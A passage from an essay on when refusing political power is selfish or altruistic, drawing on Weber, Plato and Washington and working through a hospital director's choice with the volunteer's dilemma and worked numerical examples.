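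Max Weber drew a related distinction in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). A person who follows an ethic of conviction does what her principles require and does not hold herself responsible if the results are bad. A person who follows an ethic of responsibility holds herself responsible for the foreseeable results of her actions. A director who refuses the ministry because she will never sign an order to close a ward is following the ethic of conviction. Under the ethic of responsibility, she would ask how many wards will close if she refuses. Weber thought politicians needed the ethic of responsibility, but he did not want them to give up their convictions. He admired mature people who feel responsible for the consequences and still reach a point where they can go no further.

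The main danger of the ethic of responsibility is that it can seem to justify almost anything, because it appeals to results that have not happened yet. Williams notes that the stakes in politics are often so large that even a small chance of success seems to outweigh a certain wrong. A one per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives would save ten on average, so a ruler could use it to justify killing one innocent person, even though he would probably save nobody. Weber leaves it to the politician's conscience to decide at what point to refuse. Walzer objects that Weber's politician suffers privately, while the people he has wronged have no way to punish him.

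Some offices involve so much wrongdoing that a good person has to stay out of them. Sedley suggests that, in Plato's account, self-taught philosophers in ordinary cities put up with worse rulers instead of governing because they could not take part in local politics without acting unjustly. This excuse requires evidence about the particular office, since anyone can call politics dirty to avoid a post they don't want.

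### When refusing helps others

A refusal can be fully altruistic, most simply when another candidate would do better. The director may also have to refuse because her time in office would harm others too much, as it would in the country where ministers have to buy off generals. Her family are other people too, so harm to them counts, but an altruist can't give it more weight than the same harm to strangers. People may also have reason to object to a ruler who takes control of their lives without their consent, even if she would govern well.

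Someone who already has power can sometimes do good by giving it up, because this helps set a limit for later rulers. George Washington gave up power twice. In 1783, at the end of the American War of Independence, he returned his commission as commander of the army to Congress, and in 1796 he declined to run for a third term as president. For almost a century and a half after he left, no president served more than two terms.

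Historians point out that leaving office also suited Washington. He had already wanted to retire in 1792, and by 1796 he was 64, tired and under attack in the newspapers. He doesn't seem to have intended to create a rule. In a 1788 letter to the Marquis de Lafayette, he had argued against limiting re-election because the country might need an experienced leader in an emergency. Thomas Jefferson did more to turn two terms into a principle when he declined a third in 1807. Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom in 1940, and a constitutional amendment made the limit binding in 1951. Giving up the army had also made people more willing to trust Washington with the presidency, so his first refusal gained him power, whatever he intended.

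The value of such an example depends on whether later rulers follow it. Suppose a popular president would do 60 more units of good in another term than her successor would. If she leaves, the chance that some later president clings to power falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, and such a president would do 1,000 units of harm. Leaving then prevents 100 units of harm on average and gives up 60 units of good, so she should leave. If nobody would follow her example, she should stay. The director can't make this argument for refusing the ministry, because turning down an offer doesn't limit whoever accepts it.

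### Leaving the task to someone else

The director may think she can safely refuse because several other hospital directors would make equally good ministers, but they may be thinking the same about her. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of N people gains b if at least one volunteers, but each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than b.

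Suppose each person leaves the task to the others with probability q. Someone who volunteers gets b − c for certain. Someone who doesn't gets b unless all the other N − 1 people hold back too, so she expects b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹). People are willing to leave it to chance only if these two amounts are equal, which means that qᴺ⁻¹ = c/b. Each person therefore holds back with probability

q = (c/b)^(1/(N − 1))

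and the chance that nobody volunteers is qᴺ, or (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

For example, suppose a good minister is worth 10 to each of the directors, and applying for the post costs 4.

| Number of able people | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person holds back | 40% | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance that nobody volunteers | 16% | 25% | 32% | 36% |

When more people are able to do a job, the chance that none of them volunteers is higher. Each person relies more on the others, and this more than cancels the advantage of having more potential volunteers.

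Altruists have this problem too, though less of it. Suppose any of the directors would produce 100 units at the ministry, but if none of them applies, the post goes to a candidate who would produce 40. Applying means leaving the hospital, whose patients then lose 2 units. If the directors care only about what others gain and lose, b is 60 and c is 2. The chance that nobody applies is then 1.4 per cent with five directors and 2.8 per cent with twenty.

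The calculation assumes the directors can't talk to one another. If they can, they should agree on one person, or take turns, as Plato's philosophers do. According to Pomona College course notes on the *Republic*, each philosopher would be best off if another ruled, but the others would not excuse any of them from ruling. Sedley likewise thinks the rota could be a rational agreement among the philosophers to stop any of them from enjoying good government without ever contributing to it.

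### Comparing the two outcomes

Whether the director's refusal would help others depends on how good the other candidate is. Ignoring what either of them needs to stay in office, accepting yields 108 units. If she refuses, she yields 10 at the hospital, so refusing is better if he would achieve more than 98 at the ministry. If he would achieve 99, the public would do slightly better with him at the ministry and her at the hospital, even though she would achieve 100 in his place. If she needed 30 units to stay in office, he would have to achieve only more than 68, after subtracting whatever he needed to stay in office himself.

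When she doesn't know who would get the post, she can use an average. Among the five directors who weigh a cost of 4 against a benefit of 10, there is a 40 per cent chance that none of the other four applies. If she holds back, the ministry yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 on average. That is less than 98, so patients would be better off if she applied. Among the five altruists, the chance that none of the other four applies is only one in thirty. The average is then exactly 98, which is why each of them is willing to let chance decide whether to apply.

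The director may also be able to change who gets the job if she refuses. If she persuades the prime minister to appoint a colleague who would achieve 105, the total is 115, which is better than if she had accepted. Someone who refuses power has a reason to look for such a colleague if they are refusing for the public's sake, but not if they only want to avoid the job.

Her own losses may excuse a refusal, but they don't by themselves make it altruistic. Suppose she would lose 5 units of well-being in office, through lost sleep and time. If she counted this loss equally with everyone else's, accepting would still be better, by 103 to 50. She would have to give her own well-being more than eleven times as much weight as other people's for refusing to be better. Many people think she may give it considerable extra weight, because it is her life, and few would blame her for declining a job that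 would ruin her health. But patients would still lose 58 units if she refused. Her exhaustion becomes an altruistic reason to refuse only if it would make her a worse minister. It would have to reduce the good she does as minister to below 42 units, given that the other candidate would do 40.

A refusal can also help others by accident. If the other candidate would achieve 105 and the director turns down the post to play more golf, her decision is selfish, but patients gain 7 units. She can test her motives by asking whether she would still refuse if the job were pleasant, and whether she would accept if the other candidate were much worse. If only making the job pleasant would change her answer, she is refusing for her own sake.

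### How people fool themselves

It is easy to answer such questions dishonestly. Williams warns that it is not at all easy to tell which motives are at work, in oneself or in others. Politicians deciding whether to resign find this especially hard, because they have committed their lives to politics. Even a minister who sincerely wants to serve the public has to consider what resigning would do to her career, so neither she nor the public can easily tell whether she is thinking of anything else.

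The director's figures are estimates, and she can change the result by adjusting them while keeping each one plausible. Suppose she secretly wants to stay at her hospital.

| | Honest estimates | Estimates by someone who wants to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry under her | 100 | 70 |
| Hospital under her successor | 8 | 3 |
| Ministry under the other candidate | 40 | 65 |
| Total if she accepts | 108 | 73 |
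| Total if she refuses | 50 | 75 |

Each change could be mistaken for modesty or for fairness to a rival. She may tell herself that she has no experience of government, that her successor will struggle, and that the other candidate deserves a chance.

Ambition can distort the estimates in the opposite direction, and in a close case one wrong estimate is enough to reverse the conclusion. If the other candidate would achieve 110, refusing yields 120 and accepting yields 108, so she does more good by refusing. But if she persuades herself that he would achieve only 95, refusing seems to yield 105. Accepting then seems better, and she can see it as a painful duty.

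People can also avoid finding out how their choices affect others. In an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007, participants chose between two sums of money for themselves without knowing how the choice would affect a stranger. They could find out for free by pressing a button, but nearly half didn't. Similarly, a director can refuse power with a clear conscience by never asking what the other candidate plans to do, and an ambitious director can accept it the same way.

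How much she gives up by a choice is some evidence of her motives. If she longs to be minister and refuses because the other candidate is better, or dreads the job and takes it because he is worse, she is less likely to be acting selfishly. But some people enjoy feeling like martyrs, and a person who distrusts every choice she would enjoy may turn down a job she would do well. She should therefore check the estimates as well as her feelings. A colleague who gains nothing either way can make his own estimates before she tells him what she wants to do. Before she finds out how good the other candidate is, she can also write down the figure at which she would change her mind (98 before costs).
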